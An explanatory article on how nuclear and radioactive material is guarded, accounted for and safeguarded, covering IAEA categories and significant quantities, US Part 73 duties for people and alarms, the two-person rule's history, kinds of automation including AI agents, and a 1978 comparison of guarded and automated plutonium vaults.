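# Automated and human custody of fissile and radioactive materials

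## What custody consists of, and which parts a machine can do

Custody of nuclear and radioactive material means guarding it, controlling who can reach it, and knowing how much there is and where. Plant operators, hospitals, national authorities and one international inspectorate divide the work. For decades they have used machines for parts of it, such as sensors on fences, cameras in sealed housings, and radiation detectors that run unattended for months. How much more they could automate depends on the task and the kind of machine.

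### Two classes of material

Fissile material, such as uranium-235 or plutonium-239, can by definition sustain a nuclear chain reaction with slow neutrons (Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues, *Colloquium*, 2020). In a reactor, the reaction runs at a steady rate and produces heat, while in a weapon it multiplies within a fraction of a second and causes an explosion.

Uranium from a mine is about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which slow neutrons do not split. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna inspectorate that checks civil nuclear programmes, classes uranium enriched to less than 20% as low-enriched and uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched in the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary. Plutonium barely exists in nature. Reactors make it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant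 can then separate it from the spent fuel. The IAEA classes plutonium and highly enriched uranium as "direct use" material because a state could make an explosive from them without further enrichment or irradiation.

For planning, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Because the latter figure counts only uranium-235, it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%. For low-enriched uranium the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, and for natural uranium it is ten tonnes of the element. These figures include an allowance for material a weapons programme would lose in conversion and manufacture, and they are not critical masses, which are the amounts that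 sustain a chain reaction in a given arrangement.

In the glossary's 2001 edition, the IAEA also set goals for how soon inspectors should detect the sudden diversion of a significant quantity: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium without the intense radioactivity of spent fuel, three months for the same material inside irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium. Longer goals could apply in a state where the IAEA had concluded that nothing was undeclared. The 2022 edition treats detection time more loosely, as a planning parameter, but keeps the older estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal weapon components. The estimate for plutonium metal is 7 to 10 days. A monthly check could therefore come about three weeks after the components were ready, although the estimate excludes the time needed for transport and for assembling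 the device.

A radioactive source is usually a sealed capsule of a strongly radioactive substance such as cobalt-60 or caesium-137. Hospitals use these sources to treat tumours, and industry uses them to sterilise goods or look for cracks in metal. No amount of cobalt-60 or caesium-137 will produce a nuclear explosion, but radiation from a strong, unshielded source can burn or kill a person who handles it. If the capsule breaks, its contents can contaminate homes, streets and anyone who inhales or swallows the material. Cobalt and caesium also fall outside the IAEA's definition of nuclear material, so its inspectors do not count them.

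### Who runs what, and against whom

Three regimes make up custody, and the word "security" often covers all of them in ordinary speech. They have different owners and different suspects.

| Regime | Who runs it | Against whom | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | The state, through its regulator, operators and guards | Thieves and saboteurs, with or without inside help | Someone completes a theft or sabotage before guards stop it |
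| Material accounting | The operator, under national rules | Chiefly insiders, people with authorised access who misuse it | Material goes missing and the books still balance |
| Safeguards | The IAEA | The state itself | A state diverts material and inspectors notice too late or never |

Nilsson (2025), who directed the IAEA's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* that nuclear security remains "a solely national responsibility". The agency issues recommendations on physical protection but posts no guards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) still describes the 2011 version of those recommendations as the international benchmark.

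Accounting matters for security because insiders can pass through the gate with a valid badge. The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015) focuses on this threat. If a technician carries out a few grams at a time and no barrier detects it, a discrepancy in the records may be the only evidence.

The IAEA evaluator Madden, in *Viewpoint*, defines safeguards as technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful activities does not go to weapons. The government that could divert the material also runs physical protection and supervises the accounts, so the IAEA plans for concealment. The methods it lists include false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant for the length of an inspection. Inspectors start with the government's declarations and the operator's books, then check them by independent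 measurement. A seal on a container does not prevent any of these methods, but it gives evidence afterwards if someone has opened the container.

Much of this regime already relies on equipment. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. Between inspections, cameras and seals maintain what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or changed the material.

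### The steps of custody

Physical protection consists of detecting an intruder, assessing the alarm, delaying the intruder and responding. Detection is the easiest to automate, because a sensor covers the whole fence all night, while a patrolling guard may miss a cut in it. Assessment means finding out what set off the alarm. A machine can point a camera at the right spot and display the picture, but a person then decides whether the shape by the fence is a deer, a contractor or a thief. That person usually sits in a central alarm station, which *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, a workshop text on the 2011 recommendations, defines as the installation for monitoring and assessing alarms and for communicating with guards and response forces.

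Walls, locks and vault doors provide the delay, and people mainly choose and maintain them beforehand. In the response, a machine can bolt a door or call for help, while the guards confront whoever is there. The guards must arrive before the barriers give way. Suppose a vault holds for ten minutes after the first alarm. If the operator needs two minutes to assess the alarm and the guards need six to arrive, they have two minutes to spare. If the operator takes five minutes to decide whether the alarm is real, the guards arrive a minute late, even though every sensor and lock has worked as designed.

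Accounting and safeguards have a slower rhythm: measure, record, authorise movements, draw a conclusion.

Inspectors weigh items, take samples for laboratories and measure radiation with portable instruments. The IAEA also uses unattended systems that measure continuously, for instance to count bundles of spent fuel as they leave reactors that refuel while running. In processing plants, some material clings to pipes and filters, where it is hard to reach. Staff estimate this "hold-up" with models that have larger uncertainties than ordinary measurements.

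An antineutrino detector can monitor a reactor's operation unaided, but it needs outside information to track changes in the fuel. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (Bernstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2009) describes a 0.64-ton detector placed 24.5 metres from a reactor at the San Onofre power station in California. It counted antineutrinos, particles that fission products emit and no practical shielding stops. The detector registered whether the reactor was on or off within five hours at 99% confidence, and measured its relative power to within 3% in a week. Over about four months it could detect the consumption of 500 kg of uranium-235 and the production of some 80 kg of plutonium, or ten significant quantities, but only if analysts knew the reactor's power and initial fuel from other sources. The method is probably useless for stored plutonium, because material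 without a chain reaction emits far too few antineutrinos.

Computers are well suited to recordkeeping. Electronic seals log each opening and closing, and software can compare one site's shipments with another's receipts. The IAEA sends governments lists of unmatched transfers, leaving out amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity (16 grams for plutonium). A person still has to find out why a transfer is unmatched, which may be due to a late form or a clerical error.

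Record-keeping becomes control when a movement needs authorisation. The IAEA's *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2019) describes control as the measures that keep material from leaving its assigned place without approval or proper accounting. A manager normally gives the approval, and a machine can enforce it by holding a door shut until it is given. In safeguards, an automated arrangement that the IAEA calls a Near Real Time System compares the operator's declarations with data from safeguards equipment. When the two match, it can notify the operator that the next step may go ahead, even an irreversible one such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel. This is close to a machine giving permission, although people wrote the matching rule and the permission covers only one defined step.

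People still carry out the last step, drawing a conclusion. An anomaly on a camera or a seal does not necessarily mean that material is missing, so the IAEA settles such cases by verifying the material itself. To reach a conclusion about a whole country, a group of IAEA staff weighs everything the agency knows about it, and internal committees review the findings. The scope of the conclusion also depends on the treaty behind the inspections. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan covered only items "to which safeguards had been applied", not the rest of those countries' nuclear programmes.

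### Five kinds of automation

"Automated" can describe a door bolt or a program that negotiates with a supplier, and how much anyone should rely on an automated system depends partly on which kind it is.

A fixed interlock ties one condition to one action. For example, a vault door that stays locked until two people have each entered a code enforces the two-person rule (nobody may be alone with the material) in hardware. The interlock is easy to predict and test, but it is also rigid, so the door will open for two people who are conspiring.

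A sensor with an alarm detects a change and alerts people to it. It can miss a real event or raise a false alarm over something harmless. Making a sensor more sensitive generally reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, which adds work for the people who must assess each one.

A statistical test can check whether a difference between the books and the measurements is larger than measurement error would explain. Its designers choose in advance how often it will raise a false alarm and how often it will miss a real loss. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability low, for example at 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors must investigate. It commonly plans inspections to have a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detecting a real loss.

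A hypothetical store shows how many cans an inspector must open to reach those levels. It holds 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, and a thief empties four of them to get a significant quantity. An inspector who opens six cans at random has about a 22% chance of picking at least one empty one. Opening 16 cans raises the chance to about 51%, and it takes 44 to pass 90%. These figures assume the inspector recognises every empty can; if the instrument misses one in ten, the chance with 44 cans drops from 91% to 87%. High confidence from sampling a large store therefore requires a lot of handling, which is one reason inspectors value a seal that spares them from measuring the same can again.

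Developers train a classifier by giving it example data and the outputs they want, and the program derives its own rule for telling, say, an authorised face from an unauthorised one. Nilsson sees a use for such image recognition in access control. She also warns that results become unreliable when data are scarce or unauthenticated, and much of the relevant data in nuclear security is confidential. Developers can measure a classifier's error rates only on the cases they have, and an adversary will try to present a different one.

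An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing steps and carrying them out through other software. With the right connections, it could unlock a door, correct a ledger or approve a shipment. Unlike an interlock, whose action is fixed by its designer, an agent selects among many actions, including some that nobody listed. A classifier's error produces a bad message that a person may catch, but an agent's error may have moved the material before anyone can step in. Language models also have a weakness that matters for record-keeping, since the output of generative AI, as Nilsson notes, can be entirely made up.

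### What it is, how much there is, and what it is for

An inspector can ask what a material is, how much of it there is, and what its holder wants it for. Instruments are good for answering the first two questions. An item's radiation gives information about the isotopes inside, and scales, detectors and laboratory analysis measure the amount with a stated uncertainty. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA's routine inspections verify the "location, identity, quantity and composition" of nuclear material, a list that does not include its purpose.

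A material's physical properties do not show its purpose. Low-enriched uranium is physically the same whether it is on its way to a power reactor or a government means to enrich it further. A capsule of cobalt-60 emits the same gamma rays whether a hospital or a thief has it. To learn the purpose, someone has to consider what the holder has declared, who ordered the material, whether the amount fits the stated use, and what else the holder has been building or buying.

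Instruments can, however, contradict a declared purpose. Suppose an operator declares that a plant enriches uranium to no more than 5%. Inspectors wipe surfaces in the plant with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse single particles from the cloths. If a particle is enriched to a much higher level, the declaration, or somebody's account of the particle's origin, needs explaining. Clean samples cannot confirm the declared purpose, because they are equally consistent with an honest fuel programme and with one whose owners have not yet decided to make weapons.

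The IAEA builds this limit into its method. When its analysts map the routes by which a state could acquire weapons material, they consider what is technically plausible and do not judge whether the state intends it. The standard agreement also lets a state withdraw nuclear material from ordinary safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor. While the material is in that use, the usual inspections do not apply to it, but the state must assure the agency that it will not make weapons from it.

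## What the rules require of people and of alarms

For physical protection, regulators decide which guards, locks and alarms an operator must have based on the type and amount of material, mostly without judging purpose. The IAEA's recommendations to governments and the US regulations for civil licence holders both take this approach, and both reserve some jobs for people and assign others to equipment.

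### Legal force

The recommendations are in the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), also known as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. They are advisory, but international agreements and national laws can make them binding. DFAT's *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry written when Revision 4 was current, explains that some bilateral agreements prescribe INFCIRC/225 as the standard for nuclear material supplied under them. Section 110.44 of the US export rules, reproduced on FindLaw, requires a country that receives US nuclear material to protect it at least as well as Revision 5 recommends. The section incorporates the January 2011 edition, so a sixth revision would not change the US requirement until the regulator amended the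 rule.

The treaty in this field is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which governments adopted in 1979 and which took effect in 1987. Its protection standards covered material in international transport. A 2005 Amendment, in force since 2016, requires states that have joined it to protect material in domestic use and storage too, and to protect nuclear facilities against sabotage. The Amendment sets out principles without specifying a number of guards. The first annex of the original convention contains an early division of work between people and machines. During storage in international transport, "guards or electronic devices" may monitor the middle category of material, but guards must monitor the most dangerous category.

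In the United States, Part 73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 73) legally binds anyone who holds nuclear material under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civil regulator. The Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons plants under its own orders. Part 73 covers the department only where a statute puts one of its facilities under NRC licensing, according to the definitions in *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules.

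The strictest rules, sections 73.45 and 73.46, apply to large amounts of plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, a fissile isotope that reactors make from thorium. Section 73.45 sets out what a protection system must achieve, and section 73.46 lists measures for achieving it.

### Which duties fall to people

Part 73 defines a guard as a "uniformed individual armed with a firearm" whose main job is to protect the material or the plant. Its definition of an intrusion alarm requires the device to alert people, specifically "guards or watchmen". The table gives the main duties from eCFR's *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites* as of July 2026. "Inner area" is the IAEA's term for roughly what the American rules call a material access area, the vault or building that holds the material.

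| Duty | Paragraph | Who or what performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Control the entrance to an inner area | 73.46(d)(9) | People: at least two armed guards whenever the entrance is in use |
| Monitor the alarms | 73.46(e)(5) | People, in two stations staffed around the clock |
| Detect entry to an unoccupied vault | 73.46(e)(3) | Equipment: alarms for entry, exit and movement inside |
| Assess an alarm from an unoccupied vault | 73.46(h)(7) | People using equipment: two security staff, by closed-circuit television or other remote means |
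| Stop an intruder | 73.46(h)(3) and (4) | People: a response team of at least five, plus other armed staff |
| Observe people working in an inner area | 73.46(e)(9) | Open to either |
| Keep material in its authorised place | 73.45(d) | Open to either |

The IAEA's recommendations for the most dangerous material are much the same. The agency asks for guards at all hours, a permanently staffed central alarm station and prompt assessment of alarms, and it leaves the choice of sensors to the state and the operator.

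The American rules set conditions for relying on equipment. Each alarm must signal its own failure, any tampering and any switch to standby power (73.46(e)(7)), and staff must test an alarm in continuous use at least every seven days (73.46(g)(3)). Detectors at the outer gate routinely screen people for guns and explosives. If a detector breaks down, guards must pat down everyone it would have screened (73.46(d)(4)).

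The rule on assessing vault alarms also protects against theft by the assessors. A guard who enters a plutonium store to see what set off an alarm has a chance to steal from it, so the two assessors must work remotely if the material is neither alloyed nor encapsulated. If it is alloyed or encapsulated, they may go in but must be searched before they leave (73.46(h)(8)). Using a camera removes the opportunity for theft and still leaves the decision to people. Someone other than an alarm station operator must also be present at, or know of, each entry into an unoccupied vault (73.46(e)(3)), because otherwise an operator could let an accomplice in and ignore the alarm.

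Paragraph 73.46(e)(9) requires the continuous use of "methods to observe individuals" so that nobody moves material to the wrong place or in the wrong way, but it does not specify a human watcher or a camera. The IAEA likewise recommends constant surveillance of an inner area when it is occupied, and gives the two-person rule as one example. For American operators, paragraph 73.46(d)(2) also requires that access to an inner area include at least two individuals. Operators can therefore use cameras only in addition to the two people, and the word "individuals" does not obviously include software.

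Control of placement and movement is the duty most open to automation. Under 73.45(d) the operator must define where material may be, keep the list of authorised places and movements current, know the identity and quantity of every item, and detect anything out of place in time to put it back. The paragraph refers to "controls and procedures" and to monitoring subsystems, with no mention of a person. A computer connected to seals, scales and cameras could in principle do all of the monitoring. (Measured balances of material come under separate rules, 10 CFR Part 74.)

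Taking material out of an inner area also requires a check against the operator's schedule of authorised removals, which specifies the properties and amount of the material, who may take it and when. At the exit, staff or instruments confirm the item's identity and amount, verify who is carrying it, and compare these details with the schedule (73.45(e)(2)). The check takes account of purpose only indirectly, because a manager accepted someone's reason for wanting the material before the removal was added to the schedule. If that reason was false, the removal will still pass, since the item, amount, person and time all match. Part 73 does require operators to detect "deceit", but defines it as falsification that creates the appearance of authorised access, whereas in this case the access would actually be authorised.

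The rules allow an alarm to replace a patrol where the material is hard to use. Scrap from highly enriched uranium may be stored in a locked and fenced yard inside the protected area if it is in drums of 30 gallons or more and contains less than 0.25 grams of uranium-235 per litre. When the yard is unoccupied, it needs either a patrol at least every four hours or an intrusion alarm (73.46(c)(6)). A thief would have to take more than 175 drums of the smallest permitted size to collect 5 kg of uranium-235.

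The rules reserve some duties to people, but under 73.46(a) the NRC may authorise other measures if it concludes that the overall system performs well enough. A company could therefore ask, without a change in the law, to replace one of the two people who assess a vault alarm. Replacing the responders would be harder, because the performance standard itself, in 73.45(g), calls for a security organisation with trained and qualified personnel.

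### The two-person rule

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, traces the two-person rule to an English railway in the 1850s. That is a century earlier than its often-cited origin in the Cold War, when pairs of officers turned their keys together to launch a missile. In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway was carrying gold from London towards Paris in safes that each needed two different keys, and it kept the keys off the train so that nobody could open a safe on the way. Edward Ager, a career criminal, had help from two contacts in the company. One gave him a wax impression of the first key in London. He copied the second at Folkestone, on the coast, where a railway employee kept it in an unlocked cupboard. When officials weighed the boxes in Boulogne, one was about 40 pounds lighter than in London and the other two were slightly heavier.

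Weighing revealed the loss but did not identify the culprit, and the full story came out only when Ager confessed sixteen months later. The locks had worked, but the railway had been careless with the keys and had not allowed for dishonesty among its own staff.

Banks had a similar problem with safe-deposit boxes, which needed one key from the bank and one from the customer. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants often handled both keys, sometimes with the customer out of sight. According to Pedersen, the committee was mainly worried about liability, since a customer might later claim that something was missing. The complaint also describes a common way for the rule to break down, in which one person does both halves of the job out of courtesy or laziness and the procedure looks the same on paper.

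The rule works only if the two people are independent, so that winning over one does not also win over the other. Each must also know enough to recognise a wrong act. Pedersen quotes a military paper on biosecurity that calls for two people "of equal experience, training and qualification". A plutonium technician paired with a clerk who cannot tell one canister from another is in effect unsupervised.

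Pairing employees protects much less against theft if one can recruit the other. Suppose one employee in a thousand would steal, and managers pair people at random. If the two decide independently, both are willing to steal in one pair in a million. If a dishonest employee instead tries to recruit the other and succeeds one time in twenty, the chance that a given employee is dishonest and has a willing partner is one in 20,000, fifty times higher.

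Several paragraphs of section 73.46 protect this independence. Teams of at least two people check for hidden material in waste, tools and packages leaving an inner area, and no one on the team may have access to that area (73.46(d)(9)). The two people who scan and seal drums of contaminated waste may not have access to processing and storage areas (73.46(d)(10)). A thief inside would therefore need an accomplice in a different group of staff. For repairs to security equipment, the rules require a team of two trained in how the equipment works (73.46(g)(5)), which addresses competence.

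Coercion can defeat the rule even when both people are honest. In 1983 robbers entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards held vault keys and each knew part of the combination. An employee had identified the guards to the gang, who poured liquid accelerant over them, gained access and left with three tons of gold. At the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, a gang held the families of two officials with vault keys. The officials worked a normal day, waited for their colleagues to leave, and then let the robbers in to take £26.5 million. Requiring two keyholders did not stop either robbery because the gangs had learned who both keyholders were and threatened them.

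Employers try to reduce the risk by checking the finances, criminal records and mental health of people in trusted posts. Pedersen asks who checks the people doing the checking. These checks also do little to stop a gang that has taken hostages.

Two people who are honest and under no threat can still make the same mistake if both rely on the same wrong label or work order. To catch it, the second person would need separate evidence, such as a new measurement of the item.

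After an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear power plant in 2014, Belgium nevertheless increased surveillance and made wider use of two-person and three-person rules, according to NTI. Investigators never identified the saboteur, but they learned that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. In the hypothetical workforce above, a third person who also agreed one time in twenty would cut the risk from one in 20,000 to one in 400,000. That person would add much less protection if all three trusted a wrong label.

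### Grading by element, isotope and quantity

The category of a site's material determines how many of these measures the site needs. The convention's second annex and the IAEA's recommendations use the same thresholds for unirradiated material. For uranium, the thresholds refer to the amount of uranium-235 it contains.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g and under 2 kg | Over 15 g and up to 500 g |
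| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g and under 2 kg | Over 15 g and up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg and under 5 kg | Over 15 g and up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 10% or more but under 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg and under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched above the natural level but under 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

Category I begins at a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth of that for highly enriched uranium. A store can therefore need the strictest protection even if it holds too little material for a bomb by the IAEA's planning figures. This is sensible because a thief might combine material from several places.

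For mixtures, Part 73 uses a sum. Operators add the grams of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more to 2.5 times the grams of uranium-233 and plutonium. If the result is 5,000 or more, they have a "formula quantity", and the heaviest duties apply. Take a plant with 3,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 300 grams of uranium-233 and 600 grams of plutonium:

3,000 + 2.5 × (300 + 600) = 3,000 + 2,250 = 5,250 grams

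The plant has a formula quantity, although none of the three materials would reach Category I alone. If it shipped out 100 grams of plutonium, the sum would be exactly 5,000 and the duties would remain. Shipping one more gram would reduce the sum to 4,997.5 and move the plant to a lower class. Moving the plutonium to the building next door would not lower the sum, because Part 73 counts material on neighbouring sites together where the NRC considers them close enough.

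The formula has no term for purpose. Two kilograms of plutonium count as 5,000 grams whether the holder wants them for reactor fuel, research or a weapon, so lying about the purpose does not reduce the protection required. Lying about the material itself could reduce it. Thirty kilograms of uranium enriched to 20.1% contain 6.03 kg of uranium-235 and belong in Category I. At 19.9% they contain 5.97 kg and belong in Category III, and the American formula does not count them. An honest measurement error of 0.2 percentage points could move the store from the strictest category to the lightest.

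The rules allow lighter protection for highly irradiated material, on the reasoning that its radiation deters theft. The international rules let a state treat Category I or II fuel as one category lower while its unshielded radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre. In the United States, section 73.50 covers many stores of such material outside reactors. It requires two physical barriers, compared with three under section 73.46, and sets no minimum size for a response team.

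That reasoning is weaker against someone who does not expect to survive, and Section 73.1 requires operators to plan for attackers "willing to kill or be killed". A dose of 4 to 5 grays kills about half of the people who receive it without treatment. At the threshold, a thief one metre away would need four or five hours to absorb that much, so the radiation would not stop a determined attacker quickly. Some reduction in guarding is still justified because the fuel is heavy, closer contact gives a higher dose, and the thief would have to separate the fissile material chemically.

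Protection also depends on the type of facility. A research reactor that holds 5,000 grams by the same formula can come under section 73.60 (FindLaw's text, as of January 2025). That section requires locks, alarms and continuous observation, and lets either people or equipment search for hidden material at the exit. It does not require two armed guards at the entrance or a response team of five. To that extent, the use of the material affects its protection, but the lighter duties come with a licensed reactor that the NRC can inspect. A holder cannot obtain them merely by claiming a research purpose.

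### Rules under revision

Both sets of rules are changing. In February 2026 the IAEA was working on the first update of INFCIRC/225 in more than a decade, with insiders, computer security and new technology among its priorities. NTI argues that Revision 5 covers insiders too briefly, since they played a part in nearly every theft or sabotage whose details are known. It proposes a new paragraph under which states would set up programmes against insider threats and review them regularly. It thinks AI could help spot anomalies and monitor insiders, but warns that attackers could use AI for computer intrusions and drone swarms. NTI would put detailed technical methods in lower-level guides instead of the recommendations, because the IAEA can update the guides faster.

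The American changes follow Executive Order 14300 of 2025, in which President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC. Chemical Facility Security News' *NRC Sends Security Rule Rewrite NPRM to OMB* (2026) traces the security rewrite to section 5(g) of the order. The commission announced its proposal on 23 June 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026). The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) states that the aim is greater efficiency, and the proposal also covers drug and alcohol testing of staff. In its announcement, the NRC said the proposal would replace "decades-old prescriptive requirements" with a performance-based framework. The existing duties were still in the published code in July.

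A prescriptive rule specifies the method, such as having two people assess a vault alarm by camera, while a performance-based rule specifies the result and lets the operator show how it will achieve that result. If the NRC applied a performance-based rule to vault alarms, an operator could propose using one person and a program, but would have to prove that this combination misses no more real intrusions than two people do.

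In 2024, before the executive order, the NRC proposed letting some advanced power reactors rely on police or other off-site forces to stop attackers and keep fewer than the usual minimum of ten armed responders on site. It also proposed allowing the second alarm station to be off site. Such a plant would depend more on its barriers, because help would be further away, and on its communications, because an attacker who cut them could isolate the plant.

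The American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) reports a plan for a new exemption from physical protection requirements in the rules for fuel plants. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) would revise the separate rules for strong radioactive sources. Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the commission stopped work on three planned rules, one dating from 2007, for the security of spent fuel and a deep repository.

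Performance-based rules rely more on the judgement of the NRC staff who decide whether an operator has proved its case. The agency has been losing such staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told a congressional hearing in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and that interns and fellows would replace them.

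## An automated plutonium vault compared with a guarded one

In the 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid Oak Ridge National Laboratory to compare human and automated custody of plutonium. *Value Impact of Vault Automation in Special Nuclear Material Storage* (McDuffee and Hamel, 1978) compared three designs for the same vault. One relied on guards, one used barriers to keep staff away from the material, and one ran automatically. The automated vault scored highest on security and cost about a sixth as much per year as the guarded vault.

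All three designs existed only on paper, and the security scores are the engineers' own opinions. But McDuffee and Hamel published enough of their calculations for a reader to repeat them.

### Three vaults for one plant

The vault was to serve a plant making 200 tonnes a year of mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium oxide and uranium oxide for power reactors. The fuel would be 4% plutonium oxide, so the plant would use 8 tonnes of that oxide a year. Those 8 tonnes contain about 7 tonnes of plutonium, or nearly 900 of the IAEA's significant quantities. The oxide would arrive as powder in 8 kg cans, each containing about 7 kg of plutonium. Each can is well above the 2 kg threshold for Category I, and one person can carry it.

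The engineers' baseline was an ordinary vault of the time. Staff unlocked the door, walked in and moved containers by hand, using a buddy system and paper records. Once the door was open, they could reach everything inside.

The guarded vault uses the same building as the automated one, but with people keeping watch. Two guards staff a post at the door on every shift, and another guard accompanies each transfer. Cameras cover the interior, and auditors count the containers every eight hours.

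In the "secure manual" design, staff still enter the vault but cannot touch the plutonium. Each can sits in its own steel-lined hole in the floor, beneath a cover that only a remote control centre can unlatch. To fetch a can, a driver parks a modified forklift over the hole, and operators in the control centre remotely lift the can into a thick steel box on the forklift. A scale at the bottom of each hole weighs the can continuously, and a counter records every opening of the latch. An unexplained rise in the count may mean that someone has reached the can. Two employees from different departments must go in together, and the doors enforce this two-person rule because one employee has the key to the outer door and the other has the combination to the inner one. The control centre must also release its own locks, and an interlock keeps one door shut while the other is open.

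The automated vault has no drivers. Machinery stores and fetches the containers and passes them straight to the production line, so nobody needs to enter the vault during normal work. McDuffee and Hamel took the figures for this design from a 1977 Oak Ridge report.

The table gives their results. Costs are in dollars of the time, and doses per transfer are in millirem (mrem). One millisievert equals 100 mrem.

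| | Ordinary | Guarded manual | Secure manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score | 3.2 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Delay score | 1.6 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Deterrence score | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Overall score | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Operating staff | not given | 106 | 68 | 14 |
| Construction and equipment | not given | $2.9 million | $12.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Annual cost, including capital | not given | $4.3 million | $3.3 million | $0.7 million |
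| Dose per transfer, all staff together | not given | 12.5 mrem | 0.55 mrem | 0.42 mrem |
| Average operator's dose, as a share of the limit | not given | 100% | 20% | 0% |

### Testing the scores

McDuffee and Hamel listed properties that affect a vault's security, such as how often staff measure the contents, and marked each design from 0 to 10 on every one. They averaged the marks into scores for detection, delay and deterrence, and then averaged those three. They left out the armed response because they considered it independent of the vault's design. Detection has five parts, three of which carry a weight of 0.8. For the automated vault the sum is:

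(8.5 + 8.3 + 0.8 × 7.7 + 0.8 × 6.8 + 0.8 × 5.0) / 5 = 6.5

The five marks cover, in order, discrepancies in the accounts, people where they should not be, misuse of the equipment, plutonium out of place, and shielding that could hide it.

McDuffee and Hamel describe the marks as subjective and their absolute values as "individually meaningless", and claim only that the marks rank the designs. On that basis, the 0.1-point difference between the automated and secure manual vaults is meaningless, but the guarded vault's gap of more than two points from both may be significant.

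The scoring favours automation in two ways. The engineers award marks for complexity, on the theory that a complicated vault deters thieves, and they count detection and delay twice, once on their own and again as part of deterrence. The marks for complexity are doubtful, because an insider who knows a complex system could use it as cover, as the companion report, *Design Criteria for Vault Automation in Special Nuclear Material Storage* (McDuffee, Hamel and colleagues, 1978), concedes. Removing the complexity marks and the double counting leaves the order unchanged, with totals of 6.5 for the automated vault, 6.4 for the secure manual one and 4.3 for the guarded one.

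Compared with the ordinary vault, the automated vault scores 4.1 points higher and the secure manual vault scores 4.0 points higher. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from isolating staff from the plutonium, which does not require full automation.

The name "manual" is a little misleading, though, because computers keep the records in that design, and the scales and latches send them data. If the guarded vault is given the secure vault's scores for measurement and record-keeping, with its other scores unchanged, its total rises from 4.0 to about 4.5, roughly a fifth of the way to the secure vault's 6.3. Most of the remaining difference comes from the barriers and the remote handling. Workers in the guarded vault handle plutonium directly while a guard watches, whereas drivers in the secure vault have access only to a locked steel box.

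### Testing the costs

Radiation accounts for most of the guarded vault's cost. The limit at the time was 1,250 mrem per worker per quarter. Each member of a team receives 3.93 mrem per transfer, so a team can make 318 transfers a quarter. Each shift has to make 2,860, which takes nine teams, although the work itself would keep fewer than two busy. The exposure limit therefore raises the vault crew from 13 people to 93, and the total labour bill from $1.04 million a year to $4.22 million. McDuffee and Hamel acknowledge that a real manager would put up shielding and rotate staff through jobs with less radiation, so the higher figure is an upper bound.

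The automated vault's costs are uncertain too. Annual maintenance is $64,800 in the main cost table and $464,800 in an appendix. The smaller figure fits the study's totals, so the larger one is probably a misprint. But at the study's rate of $40,000 per worker, $64,800 would pay for only about 1.6 workers to maintain machinery that runs day and night.

With the larger figure, the automated vault would cost about $1.1 million a year. The guarded vault would cost about the same, excluding any shielding, if its managers could avoid hiring the extra crews. The guarded vault could therefore cost anywhere from about as much as the automated one to six times as much.

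The secure manual vault is expensive partly because its designers chose to move one 8 kg can at a time. The other designs use containers of up to 150 kg for many steps. As a result, the secure vault needs 52,104 transfers a quarter, compared with 8,580 for each of the others. Larger containers would mean fewer trips and fewer drivers, but the control centre would no longer have the weight of each can.

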